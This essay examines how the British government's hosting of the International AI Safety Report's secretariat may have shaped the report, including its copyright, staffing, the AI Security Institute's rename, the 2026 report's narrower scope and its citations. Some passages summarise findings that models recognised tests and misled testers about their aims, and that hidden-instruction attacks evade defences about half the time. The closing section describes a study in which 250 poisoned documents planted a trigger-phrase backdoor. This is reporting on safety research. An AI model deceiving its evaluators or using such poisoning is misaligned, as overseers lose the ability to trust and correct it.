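The Crown owns the copyright in both versions, as the UK government's rules had specified in advance. In British law, Crown copyright covers work that ministers and civil servants produce as part of their duties, but the Crown can also own copyright that other people have transferred to it. The interim report is marked "Crown copyright" and the 2025 report is marked "Crown owned", which better suits a text by outside academics. Read strictly, "Crown copyright" would suggest that civil servants wrote the interim report, but the notice more likely came from a government template.

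The government owns the copyright, which let it set the terms of publication but does not show who chose the report's wording. It used the Open Government Licence, so anyone may copy, translate or adapt the report, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. Another government that distrusted the British edition could legally publish its own version with different emphasis.

The series numbers, DSIT 2024/009 and DSIT 2025/001, identify the department that issued the documents. They slightly affect how the report looks to others, because the recommended citation for the 2025 report includes the number, and scholars who use it put a British department's initials in their footnotes. The government filed the interim report on its website under "Research and analysis" and the full one under "Independent report". The second label is more reassuring, but the Chair had the final say under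 the same rules for both reports.

In his note, Bengio asked companies and civil society organisations to send evidence for the full report to the secretariat's mailbox at the technology department. British officials could therefore see the submissions first and decide how to sort them, as they did with the panel's comments. The 2025 report gives the same address but asks readers with questions about content to also write to the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila. This was a sensible change because it let people reach the scientists without going through the host government.

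Ministers wrote forewords to both versions. For the interim version, they were Donelan and Lee Jong-Ho, the science minister of South Korea, which was about to co-host the Seoul summit. For the full report, Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, signed a joint foreword with the French AI minister, Clara Chappaz. The forewords are political. Kyle and Chappaz called for "bold and ambitious action" and declared that there would be no adoption of AI without safety. The rule on policy neutrality barred the report's writers from making such statements. The ministers signed the forewords, so a careful reader can separate them from the science. But they come before the executive summary, so many officials may have read a minister's account of the findings first.

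Both versions have a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of any government that supported it. The UK government has since withdrawn its page for the 2025 report and directed readers to the report's own website. But the 2026 report has a DSIT series number, and the secretariat still uses its old mailbox at the department.

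## The 2025 change of name and the decision to keep the secretariat

The 2024 rules covered one report in two versions, so the secretariat had finished its job when the second version came out on 29 January 2025. The UK government chose to keep the role. In a press release that day, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, it promised to continue providing the secretariat until a "suitable long-term international home" was agreed. Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025. According to the government's web page for the report, it had agreed the hosting arrangement with the participating countries.

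The promise had no end date. Officials did not explain what would make a home suitable or how many countries had to agree on it. They said only that discussions at the United Nations, among the national AI safety institutes and elsewhere would inform the choice. Such an arrangement can last a long time, because if the choice needs everyone's consent, one government that prefers the present host can prevent a move by doing nothing. The promise also made practical sense, because without it the report would have had no staff while governments argued about where to put the secretariat.

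Bengio outlasted the promise about his own job, and still chaired the report that came out in February 2026.

### Paris and Munich

Within two weeks, Britain had publicly disagreed with most of the governments for which it was hosting the report. The Paris summit ended on 11 February with a declaration on AI. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. They promised to make AI accessible, ethical, safe and sustainable, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and repeated their commitment to start a UN scientific panel on AI. They did not mention the International AI Safety Report, although the report was written for this summit.

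Britain and the United States did not sign the declaration. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with harder questions about national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, but Downing Street denied that Britain was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that had reviewed the 2025 report, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in the declaration.

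Of the 30 countries with a nominee on the 2025 report's panel, 24 signed the Paris declaration. The other six were Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. A country did not have to sign it to host a secretariat, and Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. But a host depends on other governments' goodwill, and Britain may have lost some by not signing the declaration.

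Three days later, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Its staff were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. They were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

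The UK government's press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, for example through a scheme that supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

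Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". This was partly true. The institute had tested models for dangerous abilities from the start, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that its focus had always been on security. But in 2023 Sunak had promised that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute kept some social questions on its agenda after the change. In June 2026 it listed among its research areas how AI might influence people's views and how society could become more resilient as AI spreads.

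Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report in the speech, the letter and the written statement, each time to argue that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He did not mention in any of them that the institute he was renaming housed the report's secretariat. Onwurah's committee already knew, because he had told it in January, but his audience in Munich may well have taken the report for an entirely independent opinion. The citations are clear evidence that a minister used the report to justify the institute's work, but because he belonged to the host government, they do not show that the report influenced anyone abroad.

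He ended the speech by calling on "the democratic world" to maintain its leadership in AI. China and Saudi Arabia both had nominees on the panel his officials convened. The remark gave both governments reason to doubt the host's neutrality, even if it did not affect how the secretariat handled their comments.

### How people read the new name

Critics mostly worried about what the institute would stop doing. Birtwistle told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that bias was no longer in its scope, and pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

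Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, which favors faster AI adoption, also criticized the change. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she argued that the government was focusing even more on narrow risks when it should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good uses of the technology.

In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, partly welcomed the change. She hoped the British institute might now examine the risks of using advanced AI in defence. She warned that superficial checks could clear such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release about the new name also announced a partnership between the government and the AI company Anthropic.

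The supporters in that press release had a stake in the matter. Hogarth chaired the institute, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to keep working with it but did not comment on the name.

*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, treats the new name and the refusal to sign in Paris as part of the same shift towards American priorities. The dates only partly support this reading. The Trump administration had made its priorities plain by February, but it renamed its own AI Safety Institute in June, four months after the UK renamed its institute.

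### The staff before and after

These arguments were about the institute's research, so the secretariat's staff lists are better evidence of how the change affected the report. Every edition names the staff and their employer, starting with the first full report, which the UK government published in January 2025.

| Publication | Institute staff | Mila staff | Mila's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 report (January 2025) | 8 | 2 | 20% |
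| First Key Update (October 2025) | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| Second Key Update (November 2025) | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| 2026 report (February 2026) | 9 | 5 | 36% |

The institute's team stayed about the same size after the name change, but only four of its eight staff from January 2025 were still listed in October, and three of those four appear in the 2026 report. Mila's team more than doubled, and both of its original staff stayed throughout.

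Turnover like this is common in the civil service, and nothing connects it to the new name. An official who joined in 2025 had to learn the process from colleagues, from Mila or from Bengio, who had been there since 2023, so it is less likely that the institute's staff were steering him. The secretariat also looks more like the Chair's own office than it did, since more than a third of its named staff work for the research centre he founded. This should reassure readers who worry about British influence, but not those who worry about Bengio's.

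Headcounts are a crude measure because they give the same weight to someone who works on the report one day a week as to someone who works on nothing else. The lists also do not show which people advise the Chair and which handle logistics.

Bengio planned the 2026 edition from February 2025, the month the institute changed its name, to July. His two outside advisers for this phase, Privitera and Mindermann, had been the lead writer and the scientific lead of the first report. According to Bengio and colleagues, they became consultants in July, and two new lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, led the drafting. None of the four worked for the institute.

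A secretariat's advice may matter most during planning, because there is no draft yet for anyone else to object to. Bengio narrowed the scope of the next report after consulting widely, but he does not say in his foreword whom he consulted. The two advisers are a plausible source of ideas from outside the British government, but the institute's staff could also have advised him, as they had been invited to do under the 2024 rules for the first report.

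### A separate website and the same owner

After the 2025 report, the government also moved the series from its own website to one that belongs to the report alone.

Responsibility for publicity also shifted towards the Chair's office. DSIT, the technology department, had announced the 2025 report and listed only its own press office as a contact. The Office of the Chair announced the second Key Update from Montreal in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), which listed Mila's press contact before the department's. Bengio alone wrote the forewords to both Key Updates, the first publications in the series without a minister's foreword.

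The February 2026 report again had ministerial forewords, one by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and one by Ashwini Vaishnaw of India. Narayan wrote of a "secure future" and of "security, opportunity and growth", and his foreword uses the word "safety" only in the report's title. A year earlier, Kyle and his French colleague had written that "safety brings trust". The government's new vocabulary therefore appeared in the British foreword, although the report kept "Safety" in its title.

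The copyright page changed much less. The Crown still owns the copyright in both Key Updates and the 2026 report, and all three have DSIT series numbers and list the secretariat's mailbox at the department for questions. The published rules did not require Crown ownership of these publications, because paragraph 21 of the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gives the Crown only the two versions of the first report. Either someone decided to keep the same arrangement for the later publications or no one considered changing it.

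### Why the Key Updates began

AI companies release new models every few months, and a yearly report cannot cover them promptly. OpenAI's o3 results, for example, came out after the writers had stopped work on the first full report, and Bengio had to add a note about them himself. A Key Update lets the writers cover such news themselves. In the foreword to the first Key Update, Bengio explained that significant changes in AI could happen within months, sometimes weeks.

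The first Key Update, which the UK government issued as DSIT 2025/033, covers capabilities and the risks they create. Its main finding is that developers had made large gains by training models to work through problems step by step, whereas earlier progress had come mostly from building larger models. Several models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best models solved over 60 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, up from about 40 percent in late 2024.

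The report interpreted such scores cautiously, noting that models did much worse on realistic workplace tasks and that the overall effect on jobs and wages was still small. In laboratory studies, a few models had recognised that they were being tested and had misled the testers about their abilities or aims.

The second update, which the UK government issued six weeks after the first as DSIT 2025/042, is about safeguards. With ten attempts, attackers who hid instructions in a model's input could still get past its defences about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave when given a particular prompt. At least 12 companies had written safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to test and control more capable models, more than double the number a year before. The update leaves society's ability to withstand harm from AI to the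 2026 report.

In short documents like these, a minister's idea of what AI can do depends a good deal on which figure the writers choose. The first Key Update measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a human. By that measure, the best systems had gone from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. A few months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 report that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes. Both figures can be right, since the second requires more reliability.

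### What faster publication did to the secretariat

The secretariat had more than eight months between the interim report and the full one. In the winter of 2025–26 it released three publications in about four months, with 41 days between the two Key Updates. Each needed writers, comments from the panel, copy-editing and publicity, so the staff must have worked on more than one at a time.

The Key Updates seem to have received less review than the 2026 report. In the report, Bengio and colleagues thank about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies as reviewers. The Key Updates list no reviewing organisations. The first thanks five outside experts for support and comments, and the second thanks three. The panel commented on both, but the contributor pages do not show how long it had to comment.

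With fewer reviewers, a slanted sentence is more likely to get through. Someone also has to decide which developments deserve an update, a question that hardly comes up in a yearly report that covers everything. The Chair presumably decides, but he is likely to ask the people who keep the schedule. The 2024 rules don't cover this because they apply only to the first report. But frequent publication lets the writers correct any slant within months.

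Publishing updates between the yearly reports also makes the secretariat harder to move. With only a yearly report, a new host could take over in the pause after publication. A host that took over in the autumn of 2025 would have inherited two unfinished updates and an unfinished full report.

### The institute's place in government and its budget

Sources disagree about which part of government the institute belonged to in late 2026. At the end of November, its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on the institute's website. The page's footer still listed the institute under DSIT, which ministers had broken up in July. Some other accounts place it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

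The institute is officially part of the Cabinet Office, as the UK government announced at the time. The government's fact sheet on the changes mentions the institute in a passage about the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister. This probably explains the confusion. The Cabinet Office also announced the institute's new vice-chair in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

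Jade Leung, who co-wrote the institute's 2024 account of how the report fitted into its strategy, became security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce at the same time. The taskforce runs the government's overall AI strategy and looks for ways to use AI for growth. Ministers did not mention the secretariat in the fact sheet, so it presumably moved with the institute. If so, the officials who organise the report now work closer to both the prime minister and the people whose job is to promote AI than they did in 2024.

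The secretariat is probably cheap to run. In June 2026 the institute said its funding was £66 million a year, but it gave no separate figure for the secretariat. If all nine officials listed in the 2026 report worked on it full-time and each cost £100,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be £900,000, or about 1.4 percent of the institute's budget. This leaves out meetings, translation, any fees for writers and the cost of Mila's five people. Even if the real figure were several times higher, a medium-sized government could afford it, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to finding another host.

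## The narrower scope of the 2026 report

In the month the institute changed its name, Bengio began planning an edition that would cover fewer risks than the last. It came out on 3 February 2026. He wrote in the foreword that "following extensive consultation" he and his colleagues had narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They added in a footnote that the 2025 report had also covered issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

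The choice of scope is a good place to look for British influence because it determines what every later draft covers. Bengio also left out bias, which ministers had just said the institute would not work on.

### The two contents lists

The table compares the risks covered in the 2025 report, as the UK government published it, with those in the 2026 report. The page counts are approximate because they run from the start of one section to the start of the next.

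| Subject | Pages, 2025 | Pages, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content that harms individuals | 5 | 5 | Kept, with more emphasis on crime |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 | Kept, no longer limited to public opinion |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 | Kept |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 | Kept |
| Reliability | 4 | 5 | Kept |
| Bias | 8 | – | Dropped |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 | Kept |
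| Labour markets | 9 | 5 | Kept |
| Global divide in AI research and development | 4 | – | Dropped as a section |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | – | Partly merged into a section on challenges for policymakers |
| Environment | 11 | – | Dropped |
| Privacy | 5 | – | Dropped |
| Copyright | 5 | – | Dropped |
| Human autonomy | – | 7 | Added |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | 8 | 6 | Moved to the chapter on managing risks |
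| Society's resilience to harm from AI | – | 8 | Added to the chapter on managing risks |

The 2026 report removed six sections from the risk chapter, but the footnote names only four subjects. The other two sections covered the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't, and the dominance of a few companies. Parts of both remain in the chapter on managing risks. There the report warns that a fault in one widely used model could spread to all the hospitals, banks and schools that rely on it, and a chart shows that American developers produced 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024. But the report mostly treats concentration as a difficulty for regulators and gives less attention to its effect on the countries left behind.

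In 2025, the four subjects in the footnote filled 29 of the 87 pages on individual risks, and the other two brought the total to 38. The 2026 report does not cover security at greater length. The sections on malicious use, which cover fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons, take up 26 pages in both editions, while the pages on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control together fell from 26 to 22. Security looks more prominent in the 2026 report mainly because so much else was removed. Malicious use now fills about half of the pages on individual risks, up from 30 percent.

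### A loose definition

The International AI Safety Report 2026 justifies its narrower focus by what it calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on weak evidence may be stuck with a bad policy, but one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The report argues that this dilemma is worst, and the report itself most useful, where the scientific evidence is weakest.

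This aim is sensible, but the report's list of risks doesn't follow from it. The section on fake content describes tools that are often free or cheap and need no technical skill, so they are not at the frontier of AI. The environment has a fair claim to be a frontier issue, since the report estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of American homes. This harm arguably comes from the size of the data centres and has little to do with what the models can do, but the evidence about it is also thin. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the environment among the subjects on which scientists cannot yet draw confident conclusions, partly because companies have no standard way to measure and report their impact.

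The definition therefore left Bengio and his advisers a good deal of choice. The UK government's 2024 rules gave him the final say on scope, but under paragraph 4, reports should aim to be "comprehensive" about the risks of whichever AI systems are in scope. Unlike the Chair's powers, this principle is not limited to the first report. The 2026 edition is still about all general-purpose AI, yet it describes its risk chapter as "not an exhaustive survey". Unless the rules have changed without an announcement, the report no longer follows that principle.

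### Making room for the UN panel

In his foreword, Bengio also argued that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The dates only just allow this explanation. The UN was already discussing the panel while he was planning the report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which recommends how the panel should work, refers to a draft plan dated 19 March 2025. But according to the United Nations, the General Assembly did not create the panel until 26 August, after the planning phase had ended. Minkara notes that the members' terms began on 12 February 2026, nine days after Bengio's report came out.

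Bengio was therefore leaving subjects to a UN panel that did not yet exist. He could reasonably expect the panel to cover them, since governments wanted it to assess the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers most of them, but briefly. The panel mentions AI's growing use of energy and water, its greenhouse gas emissions and its electronic waste, and promises a separate brief on the environment. It also describes AI surveillance as a threat to privacy.

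The panel's discussion of discrimination concentrates on language. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The report has no section on copyright. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so governments that relied on the two series would have had little information on some of these subjects for a year or more.

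The two reports also overlap more than Bengio's explanation suggests. The UN panel's report discusses labour markets and AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, and Bengio kept both topics in his. The UN report also gives considerable space to frontier risks, such as a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in a very secure operating system. If Bengio had wanted the reports to cover separate topics, he could have left jobs to the UN along with the environment. He was also well placed to coordinate the two once he became co-chair of the UN panel, as Mila announced.

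His claim of "extensive consultation" is harder to check because he didn't name anyone he consulted. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, an account of the 2026 edition by the sustainable development think tank IISD, lists shaping the scope among the Expert Advisory Panel's tasks. But Bengio and colleagues limit the panel's role to technical feedback. Some members may have advised him on scope before they saw any draft, though the UK government's July 2025 list still had no nominee for Australia.

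That summer the UK government wrote on its web page about the panel that the second report "will build on the content of the first". Anyone who relied on this page would not have known that the report was about to drop bias and the environment, and so would have had no reason to object in time.

### The case for a British security agenda

The suspicion that the secretariat carried the British government's priorities into the report rests partly on the timing, but the subjects also match fairly well. All the priorities ministers gave the institute in February 2025, from weapons to fraud, appear in the 2026 report. So do two of the research areas the institute listed in June 2026, society's resilience and AI's influence on people's views.

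Most of this overlap proves little because the 2025 report covered nearly all the same subjects before the institute changed its name. Resilience is the only subject that gained its own section in 2026. But the institute published its list in June 2026, after the report came out, so the list does not show that the institute had the idea first.

The new name also does not explain most of the omissions. Of the subjects Bengio dropped, only bias was clearly one that ministers had excluded from the institute's work. They had not excluded the environment or copyright.

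The section on labour markets is the best evidence against a pure security agenda. It covers wages, hiring and inequality, which a security agency would have little reason to keep in a shorter report. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but others found that employment of young workers had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. The section also covers how AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. According to one estimate, AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

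The new section on human autonomy is as long as the one on cyberattacks, and most of it does not concern hostile states or criminals. It covers whether people lose skills when they hand tasks to AI. In one clinical study, doctors who had used AI for three months became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took more effort. The section also describes some heavy users of AI companions who became lonelier, though other studies found that chatbots reduced loneliness or made no difference.

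This section is weaker evidence than the one on jobs, because the institute also studies how AI influences people. The International AI Safety Report also mentions the concern that people who rely too much on AI may become worse at overseeing it. That connects autonomy to loss of control, which has worried Bengio for years. He may have wanted the section for that reason, and if so, the mix of subjects fits his interests better than those of a ministry that had just made fraud and weapons its top priorities.

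The writing group changed along with the scope. The 2025 writers who did not return in 2026 included Deborah Raji, known for auditing AI systems for bias; Emma Strubell, who has studied the energy cost of training them; Florian Tramèr, who works on privacy; and Shayne Longpre, who has traced where training data comes from and who licensed it. The newcomers included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a group that studies the effects of very rapid AI progress, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

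Under the 2024 rules the secretariat advised on who should write, so its staff may have influenced these changes. More likely, the scope determined the choice of writers, since a report without a section on the environment doesn't need a specialist in energy use. Either way, fewer people in the writing group had reason to object to what was left out.

No known public document shows the secretariat proposing, supporting or opposing the narrower scope. Its staff could have suggested it to Bengio in private, or they might not have needed to. If Bengio already wanted to concentrate on frontier risks, the institute would have been receptive in 2025. It might have been less enthusiastic about a proposal to spend more pages on bias.

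### Back to Bletchley

Bengio and colleagues also link the new scope to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 summit. They quote its emphasis that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". These include misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. The original plan for the report was also to summarise research on frontier AI, so the 2026 edition is arguably closer to what the governments asked for than the 2025 edition was.

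But the declaration was already in force when Bengio and his colleagues wrote the broad 2025 report, so something else must explain why they narrowed the next one. The governments at Bletchley also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, as the writers acknowledge, so the writers could have quoted the declaration in support of keeping bias and privacy.

Even if the narrower scope is a return to the emphasis of the 2023 Bletchley summit, that emphasis was partly British, because the British government chose frontier risk as the summit's main theme. If British priorities did shape the 2026 report, they may have done so through the original commission, without the secretariat intervening in 2025.

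Bengio's account remains the most plausible of the three, if one reads "complement" loosely. He had the power to narrow the scope and public reasons to do so, and he kept subjects that a security ministry would probably have cut first. The declaration gave him a respectable precedent. British encouragement may have made the decision easier, but the public record doesn't show that it was necessary.

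### A policymaker's picture of the risks

A minister deciding whether a welfare agency may use AI to pick out suspicious claims would have found eight pages on bias in the 2025 report. The closest material in the 2026 report is the section on reliability, which covers invented legal cases, faulty code and bad medical advice. Bias is a different problem, because a system can be right about most claimants and still wrongly accuse one ethnic group far more often than another, which its overall error rate would not show.

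The 2026 report treats AI's energy use as a supply problem, no longer as a harm. It cites a forecast that AI will use 7.4 percent of American electricity by the end of 2030, and concludes that a power shortage probably won't slow the growth of computing before then. This is useful to someone who wants to know how fast AI will improve, but the passage doesn't cover the effects of data centres on water or carbon emissions, which a minister responsible for either would need to know.

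The 2026 report mentions copyright mainly as an example of secrecy. AI companies disclose little about their training data, and the report notes that this can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. It also mentions privacy in passing, for instance where an AI agent sends a user's private image to an outside service, but has no equivalent of the 2025 report's separate section on technical ways to protect privacy.

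A minister who reads only the executive summary may not realise that anything is missing. The summary states that the risks of general-purpose AI "fall into three categories", and then lists the eight risks that the report covers. The footnote a few pages earlier names the four omitted subjects. The report warns that including a risk doesn't mean it is likely or severe, but it doesn't warn that an omitted risk may be serious.

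The narrower scope has advantages, though. Most governments have data protection authorities, courts and environment ministries that can deal with some of the missing subjects, but few have anyone who can judge whether a model might help a novice make a biological weapon. The 2026 report also includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, which help governments plan for several possible futures. A country with no AI testers of its own may find this material more useful than another summary of the research on copyright.

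The loss of the section on the global divide is harder to defend, because the countries most affected are also the least able to replace it. A small country can write its own privacy law, but it can't easily find out how far it is falling behind in computing power and research. The 2026 report still states that adoption is above 50 percent in some countries and probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but adoption is only part of the divide. A country may have millions of users and still have no say in how companies build the systems.

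### How people responded

Direct comment on the narrower scope is hard to find, and some readers seem to have missed the change. On the day of publication, Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* listed the environment among the threats the report covered. IISD's account described the three categories of risk without mentioning that the environment had been dropped, although the think tank works mainly on sustainable development.

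The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose country was hosting the next summit, welcomed the report in his foreword. But he described it as broader than it was, writing that it reviewed the "concentration of power", which no longer had a section of its own. He added that for India and the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data was essential. He did not criticise the report's scope, though much of what he asked for belonged to the subjects that Bengio had cut.

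More organisations from Africa and India reviewed the 2026 report than had reviewed the previous one. They included the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Kenyan company Qhala and India's Digital Futures Lab. The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose Michael Birtwistle had objected when the AI Security Institute stopped working on bias, also reviewed the report. Any of these organisations could have used their review comments, which remain private, to protest against the omissions. But the scope was probably settled by the time they saw a consolidated draft, so being listed as reviewers doesn't show that they approved of it.

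Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and its nominee on the 2025 advisory panel, stressed the divide when the UN published its own report in July 2026. He warned in the UN's announcement that AI could widen inequality and leave communities dependent on systems "built without them in mind". His remark shows that a senior official close to both projects considered the divide a central concern, though he was not commenting on Bengio's decision.

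The clearest published criticism of this kind of emphasis is also about the UN report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They noted that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they did not question anyone's integrity. They objected that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its subjects, so readers could not tell whether the emphasis reflected the importance of the risks or the panel's membership. Readers of the 2026 safety report have the same difficulty with Bengio's unnamed consultation.

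## The institute's own research as evidence in the report

The institute studies several of the subjects that Bengio kept in the 2026 report, so its researchers could affect the report without the secretariat's help by publishing work that the writers found useful. This influence is legitimate, and it is easier to trace than a private conversation between an official and the Chair because the writers list what they cite.

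### Counting the references

A reasonable rule is to count a work as the institute's own if the institute published it or at least one of its authors was on the institute's staff. By one count, the 2026 report has 1,451 references. The first 818 include eight works that the institute published, one of them under the name of its parent department alone, and at least eight more that its staff helped to write. These 16 works make up about 2 percent of the 818, and two of them describe the same study.

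This count covers only the first 818 references, which run from the start of the report to the section on human autonomy. It leaves out nearly all the new sources in the chapter on managing risks. That chapter covers safeguards and open-weight models, which the institute works on a good deal, so the institute's share of the remaining references is probably higher. But even if that share were three times as high, the institute would account for less than 4 percent of the whole list. The figure for staff papers is also a minimum, because the list gives no employers and shortens long author lists.

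A stricter rule, which counts only works that name an organisation as author or publisher, makes it easier to compare the institute with others:

| Organisation | Works among the first 818 references |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 |
| Anthropic | 20 |
| Epoch AI | 19 |
| The institute | 8 |
| METR | 7 |

METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, is the closest equivalent to the institute in the table, and the two have nearly the same number of references. Companies have far more, with about 170 of the 818, which is roughly a fifth of the list and ten times the institute's share. That count covers the references Bengio and colleagues marked with an asterisk because a company published them or most of their authors work for one.

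Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on how companies train AI models, has had at least one researcher in the writing group for every edition, and the writers cite it more than twice as often as they cite the institute. If a high citation count were enough to show favouritism, the case would be stronger for Epoch than for the institute. But Epoch also maintains some of the best public data on computing power and AI training, so a writer who needed such figures would probably use its data anyway.

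Four of the institute's eight publications cited in the report contain no findings about AI risks. They are a description of its approach to testing, a protocol for getting a model to show what it can do, a guide to software for running tests safely, and its research agenda. The agenda is the oddest of these to cite, because a list of planned studies is not evidence about AI. The writers may have cited it as an example of work under way. Still, citing it draws readers' attention to the institute's priorities in a way that citing a test result doesn't.

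The interim report could cite little of the institute's research, because the institute was six months old and published its first test results on 20 May 2024, three days after the report came out. References 41 to 127 of the report, which mostly concern what AI models can do, include nothing the institute published. Any increase in citations of its work since then would partly reflect the institute's growth.

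### The studies behind the citations

Counting citations gives a passing mention the same weight as the only source for an important number, so it is more useful to look at what individual studies found and whether the report's claims would still be supported without them. The 2026 references are numbered in order of first use, so the list also shows roughly where each study first appears.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 people that used 19 AI models to argue about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a bigger model had smaller effects. The researchers also checked 466,769 of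 the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues make the simpler claim that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs in experiments. They had plenty of other evidence for this. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) had shown in *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues* that AI-written messages could change people's views. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) went further in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, in which the human competitors earned bonuses for success. The claim would stand without the institute's experiment, but the report would have much weaker evidence on which techniques make a model persuasive.

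The institute's work matters less in the section on cyberattacks. For its first test results, *Advanced AI Evaluations at AISI: May Update* (2024), staff gave hacking challenges to five models already in public use. Several models solved challenges meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with those for university students. The institute did not name the models, so nobody else could repeat the tests. By February 2026, the results were badly out of date. The report lists the results next to papers on contaminated benchmarks and on the difficulty of measuring a model's full ability, which suggests that they were included to make a point about testing.

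Bengio and colleagues rely on AI companies' own security analyses for their main new finding about cyberattacks, that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real operations. The companies can see how customers misuse their models, which the institute mostly can't. A reader worried about biased sources has more reason to look closely at this claim than at anything the institute supplied, because a company decides which incidents to publish and may gain from appearing vigilant.

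The report relies more heavily on the institute for the finding that about 250 malicious documents can corrupt a model. This finding, which also appeared in the second Key Update, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science. The team trained models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and planted documents in the training data that taught them to produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase.

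An attacker needed only 250 documents to corrupt a model at every size the team tried, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to corrupt. The result makes the attack look practical for someone who can put a few hundred pages online.

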